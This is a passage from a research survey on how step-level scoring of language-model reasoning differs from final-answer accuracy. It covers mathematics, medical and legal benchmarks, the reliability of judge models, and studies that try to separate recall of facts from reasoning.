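| 0.6B | 0.1 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 33.4 | 43.6 |
| 8B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 13.0 | 44.1 | 39.8 |
| 14B | 11.2 | 14.5 | 18.2 | 47.0 | 48.8 |
| 32B | 13.1 | 16.6 | 20.9 | 47.3 | 50.7 |

The traces added between 1.7 and 6.9 points of macro-F1, but much of the overall improvement came from training on the answers, and at the 8B model size the traces lowered micro-F1. After training, the largest model ranked the confirmed diagnosis first in 36.0% of cases, down from 50.5%, but ranked it among the top three more often.

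Checking the steps seemed to help. In a test with the 8B model, macro-F1 was 9.5 with answers only, 10.3 with unfiltered traces, 11.2 with traces that met half the usual thresholds, and 12.9 with traces that met them in full. Stricter filtering left fewer traces, so their quality apparently mattered more than their number. However, the researchers trained each version only once. In their main comparison, the 8B model's macro-F1 had a standard deviation of 1.3 across training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

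The checks apply only to the structured answer at each stage, such as the list of symptoms, not to the explanation that leads to it. In a blinded review of explanations from 42 admissions, clinicians judged about 92% of the diagnosis explanations clinically valid, but found that only 67% of the discharge code explanations supported the specific code. These figures were the same with and without the checking process, and a trace's score did not correlate with how well the clinicians thought its explanation supported the answer.

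## What step-level scores reveal in mathematics, medicine and law

Unlike final-answer accuracy, step-level scores can show that a right answer rests on a faulty step, as in the lucky trace for the bladder cancer question, or that a wrong answer came from facts that are nearly all correct, as in GPT-4o's answer to the same question. A model may also state a fact when asked directly but not use it on a case where it matters. The fact is then missing from the trace, so detecting this failure requires asking the model for the fact in a separate test.

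### Right answers with faulty steps

The best-known evidence on faulty steps behind right answers is from mathematics. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families solve problems from four collections. A language model divided the solutions again into steps of similar size, and three experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest error in each solution. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more experts. It discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed.

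| Collection | Level | Right answers graded | With a faulty step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The share was higher on harder problems for every model. But 51.8% isn't the error rate of any particular model, because Zheng and colleagues chose the solutions so that half had right answers and neither the strongest nor the weakest models dominated. Discarding disputed solutions may have lowered the figure. Among the Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed on 80.1% of the sound ones but only 47.8% of the faulty ones, so the disputed solutions were probably faulty more often than average.

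All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The closest recent study is in physics. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the right answer, and 24 of those (15.6%) contained a false step.

They then looked at how each false step affected the solution. Eight were in a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, and seven were in side remarks. Another seven were slips in arithmetic or algebra too small to change the answer. In the remaining two solutions, 1.3% of those with right answers, the argument for the answer failed.

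One of the two was about whether a mute on a violin bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model correctly said the frequency goes down, but its reason was that the amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass. Like the lucky trace, this solution gets full marks even though its reasoning doesn't support its answer.

The difference between 51.8% and 15.6% doesn't measure progress, because the two studies cover different subjects and define an error differently. *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification if the solution's validity depends on it. Yeadon and colleagues don't count an omitted proof or a plausible but unsupported claim unless it leads to a false statement. Strict standards tend to produce high error rates, as in REVEAL, where 77.3% of answers had at least one step without full support. The physics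 labels are also uncertain. Physicists and a pair of debating language models labeled the solutions separately, and they agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79.3% of the time.

An inequality shows how much the definition matters. Suppose the task is to find the largest $C$ for which $a + b \geq C\sqrt{ab}$ holds for all positive $a$ and $b$. A model tries $a = b = 1$, which allows $C$ to be at most 2, then $a = 1$ and $b = 4$, which allows 2.5, and it answers 2. Every statement is true and so is the answer, but two examples can't rule out a pair that forces $C$ lower. The missing argument is one line long:

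$$(\sqrt{a} - \sqrt{b})^2 \geq 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a + b \geq 2\sqrt{ab}$$

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested for this kind of gap with 200 new olympiad-level problems. One judge model checked the answer, and four others checked the steps for reliance on special cases, logical gaps, unjustified approximations and calculation errors. A solution had to satisfy all five. Adding the four step judges lowered accuracy by up to 65.5 percentage points. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%, and its successor o3 leveled off at around 31%.

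Both models are now old, and the calculation judge was unreliable. It matched human labels only 71% of the time on a development set, compared with at least 91% for the other three step judges. The scoring may also be unfair, because the problems ask for a constant or a relation such as "≤", and a solver who finds the answer by testing cases has arguably done what the question asked. The low scores show that these models rarely proved their answers, which matters if someone wants to use the proof.

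Automated judges can also miss faulty steps when the answer is right. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) examines a metric that gives credit only when a judge model accepts both the reasoning and the answer. The study inserted errors into 720 mathematics solutions. Errors that left the final answer intact barely changed how often three judges accepted the solutions. When only the final answer was wrong, acceptance by two of the judges, V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, fell by 47 to 98 percentage points, depending on the test.

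The researchers then carried the wrong value through the whole solution, so that the steps agreed with the wrong answer. This corrupted more of the reasoning, but acceptance rose again, to 25% for V4-Flash and 54% for Qwen3.6. These judges seem to have mostly checked whether the steps matched the answer. Counts of faulty steps behind right answers are therefore more trustworthy when people do the grading.

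### A claim about arthritis, traced to its source

In medicine, *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reasoning models in 28 disciplines, mentions a model that made diagnoses with 95% accuracy although 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect. These figures seem to show a large gap between answers and reasoning. They match those in *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning* (Maharana, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether models can tell rheumatoid arthritis from other conditions.

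The study collected records of 160 patients at an Indian hospital, but specialists rated the explanations for only ten of them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each ran in four setups, some with access to earlier cases and some without. The specialists rated 10% to 40% of the explanations fully correct, depending on the setup, with an average of 30% across all eight. The other 70% is close to the reported 68%, but it includes explanations with only minor flaws. For Gemini, 40% to 60% of explanations were fully correct or had only minor flaws. The paper describes the 68% as a share of explanations in one place and of "reasoning tokens" in another.

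The more serious problem is that the model wrote its explanations from a prompt that already contained a diagnosis, with instructions to give reasons for and against it. The specialists were therefore grading a justification for a given diagnosis, which may not resemble whatever led to that diagnosis. The 95% is also less impressive than it sounds, because 85% of the patients in the dataset had rheumatoid arthritis, and a program that always gave that diagnosis would match that rate. Maharana and colleagues do show that a model can be good at diagnosis and bad at explaining it, but we can't tell from their figures how often a correct diagnosis rests on bad reasoning.

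A test with 300 cases gives a better estimate. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) converted clinical guidelines into small programs that take a patient's details and return the recommended action. Each program shows which conditions should decide a case. On guidelines held out from training, the paper's 9-billion-parameter model chose the right action in 68.3% of cases. Two judge models also checked whether the conditions it wrote down supported that action. One accepted 58.9% of all cases and the other 60.1%, so about one in eight of the right actions lacked adequate support in the text. The judges could have made mistakes, but their totals were similar.

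### Wrong answers built from sound parts

Hwang and colleagues found that, for most of their models, most of the facts behind a wrong answer are usually correct. Inferences in mathematics follow a similar pattern. *ProofGap* (2026) asks models to formally prove single steps taken from written solutions, and also to prove the whole exercises those steps came from. With eight attempts at each task, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 both proved 87.9% of the steps, but only 21.4% and 13.9% of the exercises, respectively.

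Some of that difference arises because the chance of an error grows with each step. If an exercise consisted of $n$ independent gaps, each with an 87.9% chance of success, the chance of finishing it would be $0.879^n$, which falls to 21.4% at about $n = 12$. But real exercises also require the model to decide what the steps should be. The study attributes much of the remaining difficulty to choosing lemmas (intermediate results), checking side conditions and combining the steps. In exercises on definite and indefinite integrals, the five models filled 72.5% to 92.5% of the gaps, while the best two finished only 2.5% of the full exercises.

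An average over steps would make these models look close to succeeding at a task they mostly fail. The average can mislead even more when a proof lacks its main idea. *ComBench* (2026), a test of olympiad-level combinatorics, assigned a primary fault to each proof that lost marks. The most common, at 41.2%, was a missing central mechanism. Every line of such a proof might be true and follow from the one before, in which case a grader who checks only the written lines would find nothing wrong. The Knowledge Index has the same weakness with missing facts.

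A model can also do the reverse, planning well but executing badly. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had 24 models write and check proofs in simple formal languages. The problems are abstract logic, so they require recalling almost no facts. A program checks every inference, overlooking small slips in notation and reporting the first substantive error. They found that leading models often had a surprisingly good strategy for a proof even when they couldn't carry it out correctly.

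Their results also separate models that final answers barely distinguish:

| Model | MATH-500, final answers | Proof writing in basic logic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.0% | 94% |

DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by half a point on MATH-500 but by 45 points on the proofs, so MATH-500 scores are almost no help in choosing a model to write proofs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading steps, because the problems are different and the proofs also require writing in an unfamiliar notation, which is a separate skill.

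### Facts known but not applied

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also compared the inferences in models' proofs with the models' judgments of those inferences in isolation. Models often wrote invalid steps that they rejected when judging them alone. They evidently had the relevant logical knowledge, in some sense, but didn't use it while writing the proof.

The most detailed medical evidence on this kind of failure is Med Evidence Bench, which Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. Physicians built its 1,536 items at three levels, and ten models took the test in Chinese:

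| Level | Items | What the model receives | Scores of the ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | A multiple-choice question about a recommendation | 0.975–0.997 |
| Standardized scenarios | 852 | A clear clinical question with the information it needs | 0.292–0.658 |
| Real-world scenarios | 365 | A full laboratory report, with no stated problem | 0.182–0.447 |

The multiple-choice score is ordinary accuracy. For the other two levels, physicians divided the ideal response into small criteria with different weights, and linked each medical claim to a passage in a guideline or other source. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, decided whether the response met each criterion. Let $P_i$ be the points a response earns on item $i$, $D_i$ the points available, and $E_i$ the penalty for dangerous errors, such as misusing a threshold or altering a patient's data. The overall measure,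 the Evidence Trace Score, is

$$\text{ETS} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[E_i = 0]\, P_i}{\sum_i D_i}$$

One dangerous error therefore reduces an item's score to zero. A response that earns six points out of ten contributes six if it is safe and none if it isn't. This avoids a weakness of the Knowledge Index, in which a fatal error lowers the score no more than a trivial one.

For the laboratory reports, Zhao and colleagues also scored each stage of the reasoning. The stages are easier to follow with a patient, in this case a made-up one. A 60-year-old with fatty liver disease has a level of 60 for the liver enzyme AST and 36 for ALT, another liver enzyme, with a platelet count of 120. A standard index of scarring in the liver, FIB-4, combines these numbers:

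$$\text{FIB-4} = \frac{\text{age} \times \text{AST}}{\text{platelets} \times \sqrt{\text{ALT}}} = \frac{60 \times 60}{120 \times \sqrt{36}} = 5$$

| Stage | What a good response might contain | Mean score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify information | AST is high and platelets are low | 0.770 | 0.583–0.880 |
| Calculate | FIB-4 is 5 | 0.392 | 0.191–0.624 |
| Match evidence | A named guideline treats values above 2.67 as a sign of advanced scarring | 0.165 | 0.090–0.344 |
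| Apply evidence | So this patient is at high risk | 0.366 | 0.207–0.702 |
| Recommend | Measure the stiffness of the liver | 0.160 | 0.082–0.246 |

A sixth score, for avoiding dangerous errors, averaged 0.955. The models usually identified what was abnormal in a report, but they were much less likely to do the calculation needed to interpret it or to recommend what the physicians wanted.

The mean score for matching evidence, 0.165, was low partly because the models tended not to cite sources. To earn these points, a response had to state the rule and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. All ten models scored higher on applying evidence than on matching it, so they sometimes used rules they hadn't cited. Missing citations don't explain the equally low mean for recommendations.

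The scores on guideline questions suggest, but don't prove, that the models knew the facts they failed to apply. The three levels don't cover the same clinical content, so a model could answer all 319 guideline questions correctly and still not know the rule behind a particular laboratory report. The questions also named the guideline and listed the recommendation among several options, which made them easier than recalling it unaided. A cleaner test would ask the model directly for the rule behind each criterion it missed. If the model gave the right rule, its mistake was in applying it.

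The judge model agreed well with physicians overall. On 1,296 judgments about responses by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its macro-F1 against the majority of three physicians was 0.930, while individual physicians averaged 0.904 when compared with their colleagues. Agreement was weakest on applying evidence, where the judge's Cohen's kappa was 0.697 and the physicians' ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. Doctors often disagree about whether a response has applied a guideline properly, and the claim that models fail to apply some of their knowledge depends on that judgment. The team didn't check the judge on the standardized scenarios.

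Longer responses also scored higher, by about 0.058 for every extra 1,000 characters, though adjusting for length didn't change the ranking on the laboratory reports. No physicians took the test, so we don't know whether 0.447 is poor by human standards. A busy doctor interpreting the same report might miss many of the criteria too, especially the citations.

Separate scores for each level and stage show differences that a single total does not. Baichuan-M4, a medical model, ranked first overall and on the standardized scenarios, but scored lowest of the ten models on recommendations. Qwen3.8-Max ranked third on the standardized scenarios and ninth on the laboratory reports. The correlation between the scenario and laboratory-report rankings was 0.19, but ten models are too few to estimate it precisely. Still, a hospital choosing a model for laboratory reports would do better to look at the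 scores for that level than at the total.

MedR-Bench (2025) also scores clinical reasoning by stage. As Zhao and colleagues note, its results show a similar pattern, with models doing worse at recommending examinations and planning treatment than at making a diagnosis.

### Issue, rule, application, conclusion

Law students learn to argue in steps, which suits this kind of scoring well. They state the legal issue, give the rule that governs it, apply the rule to the facts, and draw a conclusion. Suppose an offer to sell a car lasts until Friday. The buyer posts a letter of acceptance on Thursday, and it arrives on Monday. The issue is whether the buyer accepted in time. Under the traditional common-law rule, acceptance by post takes effect when the buyer posts the letter, so there is a contract unless the offer said otherwise.

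A model might state the rule correctly and then conclude that the buyer was too late because the letter arrived on Monday. A fact-checker would accept the rule, since the error is only in how the model applied it. Another model might state the wrong rule and apply it correctly. Both would get the same wrong answer, but only the second needs better legal knowledge.

Law has fewer specialized models and benchmarks than mathematics or medicine. Ferdinan and colleagues rate disciplines from 0 to 3 by how many papers offer such models and benchmarks. The social sciences and humanities, the group that includes law, average 1.6, compared with 2.32 for the physical sciences and engineering. Their survey does cite *LegalΔ* (2026), which uses a version of information gain in reinforcement learning for legal reasoning. If that version works like those in medicine and mathematics, it can't detect an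 invalid inference either.

The closest thing to a test of applying the law comes from medical research. Before relying on a clinical trial, reviewers assess whether flaws in its design could have biased the result. They answer a series of small questions about the trial, and fixed rules from Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, turn the answers into a verdict for each of five areas. Applying these rules to the answers is like applying the law to the facts of a case.

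*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) compared two ways of getting the verdict from ten models. Either the model gave the verdict directly, or it answered the small questions and a program applied the rules. For Qwen3-32B, the program's verdicts were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the model's own. The gap was much wider in one of the five areas, at 79.8% against 28.4%, but in another the model did slightly better than the program.

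Across the ten models, the most common error was a verdict that didn't fit the rules, which occurred in 29% to 56% of cases depending on the model. Wrong answers to the small questions affected 1% to 32%. The study concludes that the main difficulty is combining the answers. But the models gave their direct verdicts without guidance, so some of them may not have known or recalled the Cochrane rules. The results therefore don't fully separate knowing a rule from applying it. Giving the models the text of the rules would separate the two, and a legal test could do the same by supplying the statute.

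### When step scores add little to accuracy

In some cases, scoring the steps tells us little that accuracy doesn't. Suppose a model answers a share $a$ of questions correctly, and its traces have an average step score of $k_R$ when the answer is right and $k_W$ when it is wrong. Its overall step score is

$$k = a\,k_R + (1 - a)\,k_W$$

If $k_R$ is 0.99 and $k_W$ is 0.85 for every model, then the step score is $k = 0.85 + 0.14a$, which ranks the models exactly as their accuracy $a$ does. The precision of facts behind right answers was nearly constant across the models that Hwang and colleagues tested, so any new information about facts has to come from the wrong answers, where models differ more. Reporting step scores separately for wrong answers would therefore be more useful than averaging over all answers.

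Shen and colleagues compared their trained model with the original and with a version trained on plain questions and answers. Here too, both judges' scores for the written conditions ranked the three models in the same order as accuracy did, so checking the conditions didn't change which model looked best.

Hospital cases provide stronger contrary evidence. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten models on their diagnoses and the clinical reasoning they gave. The two scores differed by less than three points in all 3,033 combinations of case and model. The study concludes that this agreement rules out superficial pattern matching.

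That conclusion is too strong. Reasoning got a high score only if it closely matched an expert panel's. The panel's reasoning leads to the panel's diagnosis, so a response with a different diagnosis would have trouble matching it. The two scores would therefore rise and fall together even if they measured much the same thing. The result does count against the idea that current models routinely reach correct diagnoses with nonsensical explanations, as do the physics results, in which only two of 154 right answers lacked a valid argument.

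Harder questions can also reveal some of the same weaknesses without anyone grading steps. MedCaseReasoning (2025) is a set of diagnostic cases that come with clinicians' reasoning, so a grader can compare a model's steps with theirs. Shen and colleagues report that GPT-5's final answers scored 87.4% on MedQA but 55.0% on MedCaseReasoning, and that DeepSeek-V4's scored 88.9% and 52.5%. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also found a large gap between exam results and accuracy on decisions from hospital data.

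Another simple method is to change one detail of a case and check whether the answer changes as it should. Shen and colleagues did this with their guideline programs. Their model was right on 74% of the original cases. When they changed a condition so that the correct action also changed, it was right on both versions in only 51% of pairs. If the model had applied the rule to the original case, its answer should have changed when the condition did. This method can't show where the reasoning went wrong, but it needs no judge model and no decision about what counts as a step.

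All of these comparisons rely on the answer key, which is sometimes wrong. While preparing their physics test, Yeadon and colleagues worked closely through 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose official answer was wrong or physically impossible. A model that solved one of those questions correctly would have been marked wrong, and its accuracy score would not have shown that the key was at fault.

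## Whether the split describes how a model thinks

Wu and colleagues use the Knowledge Index (KI) and InfoGain, which score written text, to draw conclusions about models, for example that supervised fine-tuning adds medical knowledge and weakens reasoning. Those conclusions assume that knowledge and reasoning are distinct abilities, so that a model can gain one while losing the other, and that the written trace shows the model using them. Either assumption could be false even if the other is true. A model might have two separate abilities but write traces that reveal neither, or it might accurately describe a process that doesn't divide into knowledge and reasoning.

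### Knowledge and reasoning as abilities

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes knowledge retrieval from reasoning by how much a model has to transform information. Knowledge retrieval means recalling or identifying a relevant fact or concept with little or no change to it. Reasoning means deriving something new by combining or transforming what is available, through inference, calculation, comparison or keeping track of a changing state. Most tasks need both, so they fall on a continuum, and a task is "knowledge-centric" or "reasoning-centric" depending on which process dominates.

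For the patient with a possible liver problem, remembering that a FIB-4 value above 2.67 suggests advanced scarring is retrieval, and calculating a value of 5 from the patient's age and blood results is reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning more strictly, as a search in which the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on the results of earlier steps. Calculating FIB-4 doesn't meet their definition because it follows a fixed recipe. Working out which of several diseases explains the blood results would count as reasoning under both definitions. A claim that a training method "improves reasoning" could therefore be true under one definition and false under the other.

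Both definitions have trouble with facts that are stored inferences. One child works out 7 × 8 by adding sevens, and another remembers that it is 56. The question and the answer are the same, but only the first child reasons. Nwadike and colleagues describe the same problem for grade-school word problems. A model that has seen three of them may have to reason its way through a fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 may complete the next one from habit. (They call this middle ground "comprehension", meaning that the model answers from learned associations, without a step-by-step search but also without having memorized the exact text.)

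The bladder cancer question could easily be a case of this, since it is public and several papers reprint it. A model may have stored the link from platinum drugs and hearing loss to cross-linked DNA as a single association. It could still write "so he probably received cisplatin", and a grader would label that an inference even though the model inferred nothing. Whether a step is recall or reasoning depends on the model's training, which outsiders usually can't inspect. Wang and colleagues classify each benchmark by the operations it was designed to require, which is sensible for comparing benchmarks but can't show how a particular model answered a particular question.

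### Facts that come to mind only with reasoning

Reasoning can also help a model recall a fact, which blurs the boundary between facts and logic from the other direction. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking to Recall* with Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which let users switch reasoning on and off. Switching reasoning on or off doesn't change the facts a model has stored, so any difference in accuracy has to come from how the model retrieves them.

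They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fills in templates with the names of people and things. Nearly all of these need one fact and no derivation. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If a model gives the right answer with probability $p$ each time, then

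$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

so a fact that comes up in 2% of answers has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@100 of about 87%. A fact that the model can't reach at all stays at zero however many answers it gives.

Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, often by more as $k$ grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, it nearly doubled the score at some values of $k$. Questions labeled as needing reasoning or several steps didn't benefit measurably more than simple ones, although there were too few of them for a firm comparison. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped the models find facts rather than break questions into parts.

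A high pass@100 can also come from guessing widely. If the answer is a year, a model that names a different year each time will probably hit the right one. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) considers this explanation and still concludes that thinking mainly helps models reach facts they have already stored. In its experiments, thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It improved Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. Across frontier models, 10–20% of facts were accessible only through thinking.

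Gekhman and colleagues then asked why reasoning helps. One possibility is that the extra tokens give the model more room to compute, whatever they contain. To test this on Gemini-2.5-Flash, they replaced each trace with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again. These are the accuracies for a single answer:

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
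|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

A single "Let me think." helped less than the repeated version, so the length mattered and not just the switch to reasoning mode. But on SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved only up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

The last row comes from a later experiment in the same paper, so the comparison is approximate. If it holds, meaningless filler recovered 77% of the gain from reasoning on one set and 87% on the other. Such a trace contains nothing to check with the KI and no reasoning that a reader could see.

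The content of a trace matters too, especially over many attempts. The researchers extracted the facts the model recalled in each trace, removed any statement that gave the answer to the question, and gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning switched off. This worked much better than filler of the same length and recovered most of the gain in pass@k. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, the model named Jitari Malla. When it was also given the first nine kings, it correctly named Birendra. The filter removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so some lists may still have mentioned the answer in another context and given the model a hint.

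A model that recalls facts from memory can recall false ones. Gemini-2.5-Flash, with access to web search, checked every fact in every trace. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces with only true facts led to the right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions probably account for much of that gap, since they produce more false facts and more wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared traces for the same question. They plotted the accuracy of traces with a false fact against that of clean traces, and the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. If such a line passes near the origin, 60% accuracy on clean traces would correspond to about 51% on traces with a false fact, a much smaller drop than the raw figures suggest. Noise could explain part of even that drop, because some questions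 had as few as ten clean traces, and random error in the clean-trace accuracies flattens the fitted line.

These results partly support the KI. Traces with true facts lead to right answers more often, and choosing only those traces raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. Luck is also common, since between a quarter and a third of the traces with a false fact still ended in a right answer. But the results undermine the idea that a fact in a trace belongs to "knowledge" while its effect on the answer belongs to "reasoning". The remark that cisplatin enters through a vein looks like padding to a grader, but writing it may have helped the model recall the next fact.

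Models don't always use reasoning to recall facts unless prompted. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that adding "think step-by-step" improved the fact recall of GPT-OSS-20B by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of questions. The instruction didn't help on mathematics, presumably because the models had already learned in training to reason through such problems, and three models got worse.

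### Comparing fast answers with slow ones

One way to separate the two abilities without scoring any steps is to ask each question twice. Yang, Gao and Wu, in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, told 15 models to answer immediately and then to answer after reasoning. They treat accuracy on the fast answers as knowledge, and the difference as the contribution of reasoning:

$$\delta = A_{\text{slow}} - A_{\text{fast}} = \delta_c - \delta_o$$

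$\delta_c$ is the share of questions on which reasoning corrects a wrong answer, and $\delta_o$ is the share on which it overturns a right one. On MMLU, the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 53.9% when it answered fast and 50.0% when it answered slowly, because reasoning corrected a wrong answer on 13.8% of questions and overturned a right one on 17.7%. Larger models overturned far fewer right answers. The 1-billion-parameter Llama overturned 52.6% of its right answers and the 70-billion-parameter one 7.2%, while the share of wrong answers they corrected rose only from 29.4% to 38.1%.

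The table gives $\delta$ in percentage points for some MMLU fields. QwQ is a reasoning model from the same developer as Qwen.

| Field | Average of 15 models | Qwen 32B | QwQ 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.0 | 13.9 | 22.7 |
| Physics | 11.5 | 8.8 | 16.9 |
| Philosophy | 1.8 | 3.8 | 19.7 |
| Biology and medicine | 0.5 | −1.1 | 4.6 |
| Law | −0.9 | −2.3 | 10.5 |
| Political science | −3.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

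The averages and the results on two specialized test sets fit the contrast that Wu and colleagues draw between mathematics and medicine. Reasoning raised Qwen models' scores by 20.9 to 40.2 points on MathQA, but changed them by between −8.5 and +14.3 points on MedQA. Yang and colleagues explain that in fields that depend on knowledge, reasoning can't supply a missing fact and only adds noise.

The small average gain from reasoning on law must partly reflect how well the models reasoned, not just how little reasoning the field requires. The two 32B models differed on law, where reasoning slightly lowered Qwen's accuracy but raised QwQ's by 10.5 points. QwQ's fast answers were slightly less accurate than Qwen's (77.7% against 79.5% over all fields), so a larger store of quickly accessible facts doesn't explain why its slow answers were better. This is some evidence that recalling facts and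 reasoning are separable abilities.

The larger problem is that the split equates fast accuracy with knowledge. Gemini-2.5-Flash gained about 7 points from reasoning on SimpleQA-Verified, and the subtraction would credit all of that to reasoning ability, although the questions hardly required any inference. The error can also go the other way. The RL in *Beyond Reasoning* mostly made models more likely to give answers they could already produce, but the improvement in their fast answers would be counted as a large gain in knowledge.

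### Asking for each fact, then testing its use

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) took another approach in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, breaking each of 1,500 questions into the facts it requires. They asked a model for each fact ten times and counted the fact as known if the most common answer was right. They then gave the model the original question along with the facts it lacked.

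One question is where the spouse of the current UK prime minister was born. A model trained before a change of government may name the wrong prime minister. Once it has the right name, it still has to connect that name to the spouse and the birthplace. The other questions involve mathematics and programming with current software libraries, where the facts are the correct uses of particular functions.

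A response passes the paper's stricter test if its reasoning contains every required fact and its answer is right. GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini are both OpenAI models, and o4-mini reasons at more length.

| Task | GPT-4.1-mini without the facts: all facts and right answer | GPT-4.1-mini with the facts: all facts and right answer | o4-mini with the facts: all facts | o4-mini with the facts: all facts and right answer |
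|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia chains | 22.9% | 70.8% | 79.9% | 79.6% |
| Programming | 35.9% | 36.8% | 77.0% | 40.6% |
| Mathematics | 79.3% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 87.2% |

On the Wikipedia questions, missing facts were most of the problem, and nearly every o4-mini response that used all the facts was right. In programming, supplying facts made almost no difference to GPT-4.1-mini, and when o4-mini used every fact, its program still failed 47% of the time. A score like the KI would have been high for those failures, so the programming result fits the step-level finding that a response can use true facts and still be wrong.

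The test also checks whether each model can state the same facts it later needs, which the medical evidence on unapplied guidelines couldn't show. Feng and colleagues found that models sometimes left out facts they had given correctly when asked for them separately. Averaged over all models, 7.9% to 14.6% of facts, depending on the task, were the first to be missing from a response. These included both known and supplied facts. After one fact was left out, later ones often were too.

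Some of these failures may occur because the supplied facts contradict the model's own version and it keeps using that version. A missing fact also doesn't always mean bad reasoning. With its thinking mode on, Qwen-3 1.7B solved 75.6% of the mathematics problems, but its reasoning contained all the listed facts in only 19.3%. It may often have used another method or left steps out of the text.

Mathematics also shows how arbitrary the line between a fact and an inference can be. One of the "facts" behind a question about a triangle is the length of the other leg when the hypotenuse is 5 and one leg is 3. A model that has often met the 3-4-5 triangle can recall the answer. Another has to calculate

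$$\sqrt{5^2 - 3^2} = 4$$

and the test files both under knowledge.

### Looking for the split inside the model

All of these methods analyze what a model writes. Wang and colleagues criticize Wu and colleagues for analyzing the output text and not the computation behind it. Wang and colleagues compare 16 models on 24 benchmarks and examine the internals of a few of the smaller models.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. The researchers first measured how active each layer of Qwen2.5-7B was after the model read a question but before it wrote anything. The benchmarks seemed to produce different patterns in the lower layers. But when the researchers added the word "Answer:" to the end of every question, the differences shrank and the order of the benchmarks changed considerably. The lower layers had mostly been responding to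 how the text ended. With or without the added word, knowledge-centric and reasoning-centric benchmarks didn't differ significantly, and the researchers draw no conclusion about the two abilities from this measure.

A different test gave a clearer result. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to pick the correct option from the model's internal state just before it started to answer. If the probe does better than always naming the most common option, information about the answer is already present. These are the largest gains over that baseline for Qwen2.5-7B:

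| Benchmark | Type | Gain in probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science facts) | Knowledge | 69 points |
| BioMixQA (biomedical facts) | Knowledge | 22 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | Reasoning | 18 points |
| MathQA (mathematics) | Reasoning | 11 points |

In Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, the probe barely beat the baseline on the two reasoning benchmarks. Swapping the prompt wording between the two groups didn't remove the contrast. The contrast fits the definitions, since an answer that needs little transformation should be available sooner. But the evidence comes from only four benchmarks, and for Qwen the gains on BioMixQA and LogiQA are nearly the same. A probe can also fail when the information is present but this kind of classifier can't read it. The study didn't test whether changing anything inside the models would change their answers, and it makes no causal claims.

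Yang and colleagues make a stronger claim, that knowledge retrieval happens mainly in a model's lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. They compared the layers of two models under fast and slow instructions and found that the lower layers behaved similarly while the higher ones diverged. The same pattern could arise if the higher layers were preparing different next words, an answer letter in one case and the start of an explanation in the other. Given how much a single added word changed the other study's measurements, the location of the two abilities is still an open question.

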